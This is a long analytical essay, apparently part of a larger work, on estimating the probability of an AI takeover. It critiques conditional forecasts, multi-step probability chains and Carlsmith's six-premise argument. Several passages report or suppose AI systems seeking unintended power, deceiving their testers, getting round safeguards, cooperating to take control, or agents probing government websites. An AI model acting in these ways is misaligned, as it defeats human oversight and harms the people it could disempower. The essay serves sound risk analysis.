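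Dates also affect how these forecasts can be combined. The Future Fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% given AGI by 2070, and the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The 15% doesn't cover AGI that arrives after 2070, so it can't simply be multiplied by the 60% to give a 9% chance of catastrophe. The figures came from Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund and described his probability of AGI arriving in each year as falling steadily to about half its starting level by 2100. That implies roughly a 42% chance of AGI by 2070, and so about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by then and catastrophe follows. Including AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100 would raise the total to 9% if the risk were still 15%, but only to about 7% if it were 5%.

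Neither contest set a deadline for the catastrophe. Someone who planned to enter Open Philanthropy's contest pointed out that "will suffer" could cover AGI built by 2070 that goes wrong in 2500, and said they would count only catastrophes this century. An entrant who counted later catastrophes would be answering a different question. The organisation's judges gave probabilities from about 5% to about 50%.

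Both contests also asked only about loss of control, which excludes people misusing AGI. An entry called *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) estimated about 6% for loss of control and about 12% for all AGI-related catastrophes. It started from two Metaculus forecasts that didn't assume AGI by 2070 and adjusted them using a probability of more than 65% that AGI would arrive by then. The usual adjustment is to divide the unconditional risk by the probability of AGI. For example, an unconditional risk of 13% becomes 13% / 65% = 20%, provided every catastrophe in the 13% happens in a future with AGI by 2070.

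The combined forecast on will_aldred's Metaculus question about extinction was much lower, at 2% when 142 people had answered. But this covers only the first five years after AGI, and it excludes any takeover that people survive. The other questions in the series could mislead readers even more, because they are conditional on AGI not having caused extinction, unless otherwise stated. A forecast that people will be happy five years after AGI is therefore not evidence that they will survive it.

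### Two sceptics with the same number

Two entries to the contests have "<1%" in their titles, but they are about different events. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", listed in EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, is about whether AGI will arrive soon. David Wheaton's "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", which won a second prize from Open Philanthropy, is about one way developers might lose control of AGI, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals.

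The same difference can hide inside a single forecast, as it did with the two imaginary sceptics who both put the chance of a takeover at 1%. Call them Anna (5% for AGI, then 20% for a takeover if it arrives) and Ben (50%, then 2%). Now suppose that fast progress persuades both of them that AGI is 80% likely:

| | Before | After AGI becomes 80% likely | If AGI were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who doubts AGI will arrive | 1% | 16% | 20% |
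| Ben, who doubts AGI would take over | 1% | 1.6% | 2% |

Evidence about AGI's arrival cannot by itself raise Ben's estimate above 2%. To go higher, he would need evidence about control, such as experiments in which AI systems got round their safeguards. Fast progress could also be evidence of that kind if Ben thinks it leaves developers too little time to test what they build. Otherwise, another benchmark result would not take him above 2%.

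Some real sceptics are like Ben. In a 2023 project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 but a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by then. "Powerful" meant better than humans at the thinking required in over 95% of economically relevant fields. Progress in many AI abilities would have changed the sceptics' minds little, but demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would have changed them more.

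These sceptics doubted that AI would turn on people, and they also disagreed with the more worried participants about how long AI would take to far exceed human ability in every relevant field. So a person can be like Ben about AGI and like Anna about superintelligence. Evidence that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence should then change their forecast, even though evidence that AGI is coming would not.

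### Why a conditional forecast isn't a causal claim

In the town with the late bus, the bus is probably late more often on mornings when many passengers carry umbrellas, because rain causes both the umbrellas and the delays. Handing out umbrellas on a dry morning wouldn't delay the bus.

P(takeover | AGI by 2035) is the chance of a takeover in the futures where AGI arrives by 2035, and those futures may differ from the others in more than the date. Weak regulation or a race between companies or countries could make AGI arrive sooner and also make developers careless.

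Suppose, with invented figures again, that a race is 50% likely. In a race, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, and a takeover follows it with a probability of 15%. Without a race, AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving by then, and a takeover follows it with a probability of 5%. Among the futures with AGI by 2035, 80% therefore contain a race, and the conditional forecast is:

P(takeover | AGI by 2035) = 80% × 15% + 20% × 5% = 13%

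If a lucky discovery brought AGI by 2035 whether or not there was a race, and changed nothing else, a race would still be only 50% likely, so the risk would be 50% × 15% + 50% × 5% = 10%. The other three percentage points in the forecast came from treating AGI by 2035 as a sign of a race. The computer scientist Judea Pearl would write the 10% as P(takeover | do(AGI by 2035)), where "do" means that something brought AGI about by 2035 without changing the other conditions.

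A government deciding whether to build AGI needs a causal estimate, and even 10% may be the wrong one. The relevant figure is 15% if its programme would start a race, but it could be below 5% if the government would build AGI in secret with great care. The government also needs to know the risk if it doesn't build AGI, which might not be zero because a rival could build it instead. The answer to "What would happen if we built AGI by 2035?" therefore depends on how the government would build it and what everyone else would do.

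### Low forecasts that already assume regulation

To forecast what will actually happen, forecasters have to predict how people will respond to the danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. He assumed that humanity would make serious efforts to reduce the risks, and thought the figure would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual. Christiano, who gave even odds, assumed nearly the opposite, that developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way, so the gap between his figure and Ord's is not simply a disagreement about the risk.

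This matters when somebody uses a low forecast to argue against regulation. A commenter on a newsletter post by the writer Richard Hanania observed that some optimistic forecasters have surely allowed for the possibility of governments banning or restricting the technology. Their estimates are low partly because they expect regulation.

Suppose AGI would lead to a takeover with a probability of 10% without regulation and 1% with it. A forecaster who is 90% sure that governments will regulate gives:

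P(takeover | AGI) = 90% × 1% + 10% × 10% = 1.9%

A politician who reads "1.9%" and votes against regulation as unnecessary makes the scenario in which the risk is 10% more likely. It would be like cancelling a vaccination programme because doctors forecast few cases of the disease, when their forecast assumed that people would be vaccinated.

One forecaster might put the probability of takeover at 1.9% because they expect regulation to reduce the risk. Another might give the same number with or without regulation, because they think AGI would be easy to control. The low number therefore doesn't show that regulation works. To distinguish the two views, one has to ask each forecaster for a forecast with regulation and a forecast without it.

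Even then, regulation may not cause the difference between the two forecasts. Governments may wait to regulate until AI systems have done something alarming, in which case regulation would be a sign of danger. People in hospital are more likely to die soon than people at home, mostly because they were already ill when they went in. Similarly, a takeover could be more probable in futures with strict AI laws than in futures without them, even if the laws reduced the risk everywhere they applied.

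## Arguments that a takeover needs too many conditions to hold

AGI is only one condition an AI takeover might require. Many sceptics list several others and argue that even if each is fairly likely to hold, they are unlikely to all hold.

### Winfield's five ifs

Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering, argued this way in the Guardian in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster* (2014). He said that we may well have a problem if all of these things happen:

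1. We build AI that is equivalent to a human.
2. That AI fully understands how it works.
3. It uses this understanding to improve itself until it is superintelligent.
4. The superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. We fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". In *Apocalypse A.I.*, a column for Scientific American, the science writer Michael Shermer (2017) quoted Winfield's list and wrote that all AI doomsday scenarios involve a long series of ifs, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse".

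Neither of them put a probability on any of the conditions, and the conclusion depends on those probabilities. If each of Winfield's five conditions has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is about 3%. At 80% each it is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. So the number of conditions alone doesn't show that a risk is improbable.

Some of Winfield's conditions also lower the probability of a takeover less than they seem to. A reader named Simon commented under Shermer's column that the first two are one condition, because it would be hard to stop a human-equivalent AI from learning how it works. The AI also may not need a full understanding of itself to improve itself, since human engineers improve AI systems without fully understanding them.

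The most disputed condition is that people fail to pull the plug. Shermer thought AI was developing slowly enough for people to build in checks at each stage, such as the "big red button" that Google's DeepMind had proposed for switching an AI off. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a reply to a longer article by Shermer, objected that AI, unlike most technologies, such as cars, might build better versions of itself, in which case progress could stop being gradual. Winfield's last condition assumes that the other four have been met, so the relevant probability is that people could switch off a superintelligence that is already taking resources and might have seen the attempt coming, rather than one of today's chatbots, which are easy to switch off.

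Winfield made a second argument in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014). He asked readers to imagine that someone invents faster-than-light travel within 100 years, and all the ways people could misuse it. By the end they would want to stop the research, though nobody had given them a reason to expect the invention. Like Floridi's comparison with the Four Horsemen, this argument works only if superintelligence is about as far-fetched as what it is compared to.

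### Krishnan's equation and Hanania's eight reasons

Rohit Krishnan turned the ifs into an equation in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, an essay for his newsletter Strange Loop Canon. His model was the Drake equation, which the astrophysicist Frank Drake wrote in 1961 to estimate how many detectable civilisations our galaxy contains. Drake multiplied the rate at which stars form by the fraction of stars with planets, the fraction of planets that can support life, and so on. Krishnan's "Strange equation" multiplies the probabilities that an AI is:

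- really intelligent
- agentic, meaning that it has goals of its own
- able to act in the world
- uncontrollable
- unique, with no rivals of its own kind
- alien in its morality
- able to improve itself
- deceptive
- fast to develop.

Krishnan's equation multiplies nine probabilities, which gives 0.2% if each is 50% and 39% if each is 90%. Krishnan wanted it to organise people's thinking, and it does help them see where they disagree. But several of the factors are correlated. A competent human has goals, acts in the world and can deceive people, so an AI that could do nearly all human cognitive work could probably do these things too. The probabilities for these three factors should therefore be high once you have assumed the intelligence.

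A takeover may not require uniqueness. Krishnan argues that rival AIs would restrain each other, as humans do. He mentions that they might cooperate instead, but regards this as speculative fiction for now. If several AIs did cooperate to take control from humans, that would still be a takeover, but his equation leaves it out.

Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, starts from the other end. He lists reasons why AI might not kill everyone and argues that the sceptics need only one of them to be right. These are his reasons, with the probability he gives each:

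| Reason | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% |
| Getting AI to do what people want turns out to be easy | 30% |
| AI won't seek power unless somebody programs it to | 25% |
| AI will simply be benevolent | 10% |
| AI will find it useful to negotiate with us and keep us around | 10% |
| Several AIs will keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research will stagnate indefinitely | 35% |
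| There is no general "intelligence", only separate abilities | 35% |

For the worriers to be right, all eight reasons have to be wrong:

0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 12%

This gives an 88% chance that the worriers are wrong. Hanania then gives a 40% chance that nothing could prevent the catastrophe and another 40% chance that politics would block any solution, which leaves a 4% chance that AI is an existential risk *and* that we can do something about it. His probability that humanity ends is still 12%, though he expects that arguments he hasn't thought of would lower it.

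Hanania admits that he made the probabilities up, that the reason about programming in power-seeking may be part of the reason about alignment being easy, and that the first and last reasons are similar. If you treat each of those pairs as one reason and keep the larger probability, the 12% becomes 22%. He replies that there are more ways to split the arguments than to combine them, so spelling out every way to solve alignment would make the worriers' case look worse. But if the 30% for easy alignment already covers all those ways, splitting it up shouldn't change the answer.

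The calculation also assumes that any one of the reasons would be enough to save humanity, but some might only reduce the danger. Hanania himself says that AIs checking one another could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. If each reason, when true, only halved the danger, the result would be 38% instead of 12%. However, he also assumes that humanity is certain to end if all eight reasons fail, so his figure is too high if there is any other way to survive.

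### Ten conditions for transformative AGI by 2043

The most careful of these chains is about whether AGI will arrive, and it makes no estimate of takeover. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered it in Open Philanthropy's contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that meets the contest's definition of AGI, including its limit on cost, and that companies have already deployed at scale. They estimate the probability of each condition given the ones before it:

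| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
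| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The product is 0.4%. Most of the doubt is about technology. If nothing could derail progress, the result would still be only 1.1%.

The $25 condition lowers the total more than any other. To estimate its probability, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare computers with the brain, which they think performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ basic calculations a second. They are 80% sure that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They estimate that present hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expect it to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. So AGI at this price would probably require software that needs far less computation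 than a brain. If the cost were certain to fall far enough and the other nine figures stayed the same, the total would rise to 2.5%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they answer two objections. To the objection that they have missed other routes to AGI, they reply that their conditions are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. To the objection that they haven't conditioned each step on the earlier ones, they reply that they expect far more chip factories in a world on its way to AGI than they would otherwise, but also more regulation and a greater danger of war. Russia, for example, might lash out if it thought American AGI was about to destroy its export market and military power. This partly answers the second objection, because it shows that conditioning can make a step less likely as well as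 more likely. But if AGI that learns faster than humans already costs under $25 an hour, it could do much of the engineering for robots and chip factories, so a reader could reasonably give those two conditions higher probabilities than the paper's 60% and 46%.

Events up to late 2026 have tested some of the conditions, though none of them conclusively:

- **Algorithms.** Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research the month before, up from under 1% in February. That supports a figure above 60%, but Anthropic used its own models to rate this, and the work took place under human supervision.
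- **Chips and power.** Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year. This shows that companies will invest on a huge scale, but nobody knows how many chips AGI would need.
- **Delay.** The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed US government websites. This is the kind of event that could slow AI down, but a pause would have to last a long time to push AGI past 2043.
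- **Wars, pandemics and depressions.** None has derailed AI so far. If the danger from war is the same every year, getting through the first three years of twenty raises the 70% only to about 74%.

The conditions about cost and robots are harder to test, because no system yet does nearly all human work at any price.

Even if 0.4% is right, it isn't an upper limit on the probability of a takeover by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that cost hardly matters for some catastrophes, such as a superintelligence designing a deadly virus, because it would need to do this only once. Such an AI might not need cheap robots or vast numbers of chips either. If we drop the conditions on cost, robots and chip production, the remaining seven probabilities multiply to about 9%. That is a crude estimate of how likely this kind of AI is by 2043, and it doesn't cover what the AI would then do.

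### Marcus and the long shots of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025. In it, a fictional company builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps build the next. In the darker of its two endings, the agents become superintelligent and take over, and by 2035 all that is left of humanity is its records and some engineered, human-like pets.

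The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the scenario "a house of improbable longshots". Among other things, it requires agents to become reliable and very good at AI research within months, researchers to solve old problems about memory and continual learning, and AIs to develop drives of their own. Marcus supposes that there are eight such long shots, all independent, and gives each a 1 in 20 chance, which he considers generous. The probability that all eight happen would then be 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion.

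Marcus assumes independence "for simplicity", but that assumption is almost entirely why his figure is so small. Suppose the first long shot still has a 1 in 20 chance, but if it happens, the other seven turn out to be easier than Marcus thought, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones. The probability of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.04%, which is still very low but ten million times higher than Marcus's figure.

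Marcus also makes two conflicting claims, that the timeline moves back if any long shot doesn't arrive on time and that the whole scenario fails if any single step doesn't happen. If reliable research agents arrive in 2028 instead of 2025, the story about 2027 is wrong, but a similar takeover could still happen a few years later. His multiplication therefore gives the probability of one story on one schedule. The same method would also show that a detailed story in which everything goes well for humanity has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written.

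Kokotajlo and his colleagues later explained on the scenario's website that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median dates, which they thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after, were somewhat later. So they didn't think the schedule was more likely than not either. Marcus had noticed that only one of the three forecasts in their appendix gave superhuman coding even a 50% chance by 2027.

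He is right about how such stories affect readers, though. He mentions an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a politically active woman called Linda. Many people judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Each detail in *AI 2027* likewise makes the story more vivid and less probable.

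### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. It makes an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability, or by including stages that the outcome doesn't need.

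**People don't condition properly on the earlier steps.** A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than you thought, so your estimate of their chance of surviving the fifth should go up. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The chance of heads on the first toss is 75%. Using 75% for every toss gives about a 6% chance of ten heads in a row, but the right answer is just over 50%, because a two-headed coin always lands heads. The chance that the next toss is heads rises to 83% after one head and 94% after three.

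The same thing can happen with a chain of ten steps towards a takeover. If you give each step a 70% probability, the total is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. But if the first step's success would show that you had underestimated AI, so that each later step deserves 95% given all the earlier ones, the total is 0.7 × 0.95⁹, or 44%. The second estimate is about 16 times the first, even though both use the same ten steps and give the first step 70%.

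**People avoid probabilities near 100%.** Someone who never gives any step more than 90% can't give a ten-step chain more than 35%, or a twenty-step chain more than 12%, whatever the steps are. The same limit affects a three-step estimate in the physicist Michael Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* The Singularity is the writer Vernor Vinge's name for a transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than people. Nielsen asked how likely it is that we build human-level computers within 100 years, that they then rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and that this transforms the world. He thought a reasonable person would give each of the first two steps between 10% and 90%, and the last between 20% and 90%, so the total could be anywhere from 0.2% to 73%.

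A commenter pointed out that the last step could be split in two, for instance by first asking whether the machines would care about the physical world at all. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two halves must multiply to that of the original step. He's right about the mathematics, but the commenter was worried about how people would actually assign the probabilities. If they treat 20% to 90% as a "reasonable" range for any step, the two halves together get 4% to 81%, and the range for the Singularity falls to between 0.04% and 66%, even though nobody has learned anything new about computers.

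Nielsen had a good reason to avoid extreme probabilities. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. But a step can deserve 99% when the earlier steps almost guarantee it, even if you know very little about the future. For example, if someone has built a machine that can do any intellectual work a human can, you can be nearly sure that it can read a circuit diagram.

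**Some of these arguments treat optional steps as required.** Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of improving itself to superintelligence, and a 30% chance of taking over if it does but 10% if it doesn't. An argument that treats self-improvement as a required step puts the probability of a takeover at 40% × 30% = 12%. The true probability is 18%, because there is also a 60% × 10% = 6% chance of a takeover without self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments, complains that some sceptics find a weakness in one path to dangerous AI and then dismiss the danger. Critics have raised the same objection to Joe Carlsmith, who is worried about AI himself but estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six premises.

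### Why multiplying isn't the mistake

Multiplying probabilities is a valid method, although the name "multiple-stage fallacy" can suggest otherwise. By the chain rule, if ten things are all required and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, the product is correct however small it is. When a chain gives the wrong answer, some of its probabilities are wrong or some of its steps are badly chosen, and a critic should be able to say which ones.

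Refusing to split up the question also has risks, because a takeover does require several conditions to hold together. AI has to be capable enough to take control, it has to act in a way that leads there, and people have to fail to stop it. Someone who gives only an overall probability of 50% may never have asked how likely each of these is. If they agree that a takeover requires five steps, their 50% implies an average of about 87% per step. That might be reasonable, but they should have to defend it, just as a sceptic should have to defend 50% per step.

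The ten-step chain for AGI shows how this helps. Open Philanthropy's judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of about 10% to 45%. With the conditions Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose, a 10% forecast requires an average probability of about 79% per step, and a 45% forecast requires about 92%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimates average about 58%. (These are geometric means, so using the average for every step gives the same product.) A judge who finds 92% absurd has a reason to lower their forecast. Another judge might think that several of the conditions are almost certain to hold once the others do, or that robots aren't necessary, which would explain why they disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

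### How to check a chain

These tests work on any chain, whether it is meant to reassure people or to worry them.

1. **Write down the event that the product describes, with its date.** Marcus's number is for one detailed story happening on schedule, and the 0.4% is for cheap AGI deployed at scale by 2043. Neither is the probability of a takeover.
2. **Cross out each step in turn and ask whether the outcome could still happen.** If it could, the step is optional, and you have to add the probability of getting there without it.
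3. **Read every probability with its conditions in front of it.** Instead of "How likely is it that we fail to pull the plug?", ask "If a superintelligence already exists and is taking resources, how likely is it that we fail to pull the plug?" It helps to imagine reading in the news that the earlier steps have happened, and to ask what else you would then believe.
4. **Join two neighbouring steps and estimate them as one.** If you give two steps 60% each, but think there is a 50% chance that both happen, then your separate numbers are too low, because they multiply to 36%.
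5. **Move the most doubtful number and see what happens to the total.** If one step at 16% is responsible for most of a low result, the argument is mainly about that step, and the other nine may not be worth arguing over.
6. **Build a chain for the opposite outcome.** Avoiding a takeover might require developers to notice the danger, find a way to control their AI, use it even if it slows them down, and stop anyone else from building AI without it. At 60% each, these give humanity a 13% chance, which would mean an 87% chance of a takeover. If your chain for a takeover gives 3%, the two can't both be right, since they have to add up to 100%.

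## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and the routes it leaves out

Joe Carlsmith's estimate is a good one to check in this way because he thinks the danger is serious and had no wish to understate it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power nobody meant them to have, permanently take power from humanity, and so cause an existential catastrophe.

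### Six premises and a 5% chance

Carlsmith's estimate is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. A system could fit this description without being AGI, because it need not be good at most cognitive work.

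Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
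| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A takeover requires only the premises up to and including disempowerment, so Carlsmith's probability of a takeover by this route is 5.4%. He includes the last premise because he defines an existential catastrophe by the value of the futures still open, regardless of who controls them. If AI systems took over and then created something wonderful, he wouldn't count it as a catastrophe, though humans would still have lost control.

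Dividing 5.1% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if APS systems become feasible by 2070. This figure still covers only catastrophes by 2070, and Carlsmith says that a later deadline would raise his numbers.

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power, whatever the situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and training against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that. Testing should also catch many bad systems before deployment, unless they deceive their testers. Even so, a company might deploy a system it doesn't trust because the system is very profitable, or because a rival is about to deploy one.

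Carlsmith is unsure that AI failures causing $1 trillion in damage would lead to disempowerment, because that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of control of the world. Failures on that scale might lead governments to ban some kinds of AI, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But he thinks the situation is dire if people have already let things get that bad.

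Carlsmith warns readers not to rely much on the result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worries that the argument describes one very specific scenario, and that he mostly talks about AI risk with people who already worry about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't say how much his probability for each premise had changed, so we can't calculate a new conditional figure. An overall estimate of 10% would mean about 15% given feasibility if feasibility was still at 65%, or about 12% if it had risen to 85%. In October 2023 he wrote that other people's lower forecasts had led him to lower his estimate somewhat, but he didn't give a new number.

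### How reviewers filled in the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked people to review Carlsmith's argument and give their own probabilities. The reviewers included Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*; the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad; and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance. The forecasting company Good Judgment then put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Carlsmith (2023) reported their results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

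| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
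| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters' figures for the first three premises (feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty) multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their total is still lower than his because they thought people would cope with the results. They gave disempowerment 5% where he gave 40%, which alone makes their total eight times smaller. Their figures for high-impact failures and for catastrophe were also less than half of his.

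The catastrophe premise is partly an ethical question about whether a world run by AI systems would be bad. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to superforecasters on that question, and the premise doesn't affect the probability of a takeover. Without it, the superforecasters' figures imply about a 0.5% chance of a takeover, a tenth of Carlsmith's estimate.

Their overall forecast was 1%, although their six figures multiply to only 0.2%. Each figure is a median, and the person with the median answer on one premise may not have it on the next, so the product of the medians needn't equal the median overall forecast. They also gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance, half their figure for APS systems. The two forecasts are compatible because the terms are defined differently, but Carlsmith wasn't sure the difference justified such a large gap.

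Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about what would happen once powerful AI is feasible, not about when it will arrive. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* mostly discusses a shorter version of the argument with three premises: feasibility, alignment difficulty, and a catastrophic loss of power. Carlsmith gives these 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77%. Given feasibility, Carlsmith's estimate is 7% and Soares's is about 90%.

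Much of that gap comes from what each expects after an AI first does serious damage. Carlsmith hopes for "warning shots", failures bad enough to frighten people but that people can still contain. Soares thinks there will be few of them, because an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage can probably also kill everyone. If he's right, the probability of disempowerment given high-impact failures should be close to 100%. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising that premise.

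Soares also doubted that people would learn from a warning. He called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that it wouldn't even get governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, countries might threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change people's minds, but he thought a disaster of that size was unlikely, because the AI would have to be powerful enough to kill millions but too weak to kill everyone.

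Wallace's overall forecast is low because he puts the chance that APS systems become feasible at only 10%. If they do, his other figures imply a 17% chance of a takeover, about twice Carlsmith's. He resembles Anna, the imaginary sceptic who doubted that AGI would arrive. Garfinkel also doubts that APS systems will become feasible, but his other figures imply only a 1.8% chance of a takeover even if they do, so he also shares Ben's doubt that AI would take over.

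Thorstad's forecast is about one in five million, mostly because he assigns 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. If he used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his forecast would be 0.7%. One reader of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* laughed at the number, and another replied, correctly, that extreme probabilities aren't wrong in principle. But 0.1% is a strong claim about a problem nobody has yet faced, so it needs a strong argument.

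Garfinkel's premises multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him. In the discussion of the reviews, he said he would have guessed a couple of percent, and that multiplying so many premises might have lowered his answer. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to about 44%, but he gives 65% overall, partly because he worries about the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Catastrophes that don't need every premise

Carlsmith's 5% covers only futures in which all six premises are true. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe through the premises, and that in the other 95% of futures there is a 3% chance of catastrophe by some other route. The total is:

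5% + 95% × 3% = 7.85%, or about 7.9%

The product is therefore a lower bound on the total risk only for someone who accepts the probabilities, which could be too high. A sceptic who assigns alignment difficulty 4% instead of 40% would get 0.5% from the premises, and could add the risk from a few other routes and still end up far below 5%.

Carlsmith gives examples of routes that his six premises leave out. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A system that nobody found attractive to deploy might get out by accident. An AI without all three APS properties might still seek power. He thought these routes could add a percentage point or two to his 5%.

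The extra risk is limited because some of the premises are hard to avoid. Almost any scenario in which AI systems take power from everyone involves over $1 trillion of damage, and all of them involve disempowerment. So the missing routes are mostly those where the incentives are weak, or where alignment is easy but people still fail at it. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he didn't think such routes made up close to half of the risk. If they made up half, his 2021 total would have been about 10%.

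The premises also leave out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power. Lifland gave 30% for catastrophe from power-seeking AI and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, but the extra 5 to 10 percentage points aren't part of the risk of a takeover.

### Does catastrophe need many things to go wrong, or survival need many things to go right?

Beyond the missing routes, Soares has a deeper objection to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires all six premises to hold. Soares thinks that humanity instead needs several things to go right, and that catastrophe follows if any one of them fails. He also suspects the multiple-stage fallacy, and worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate came mostly from the number of steps. At about 50% per step, six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's estimate falls between the two.

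Carlsmith had tried to guard against this. His three-premise version also gives about 5%, but he chose its probabilities to agree with the longer version, so it isn't an independent check. He also restated the argument as the chance of avoiding the catastrophe because APS systems won't be feasible, there won't be strong incentives to build them, or one of the other premises fails. That gives 95%, but Soares pointed out that it's the same calculation, because any one of these conditions is still enough to avoid the catastrophe.

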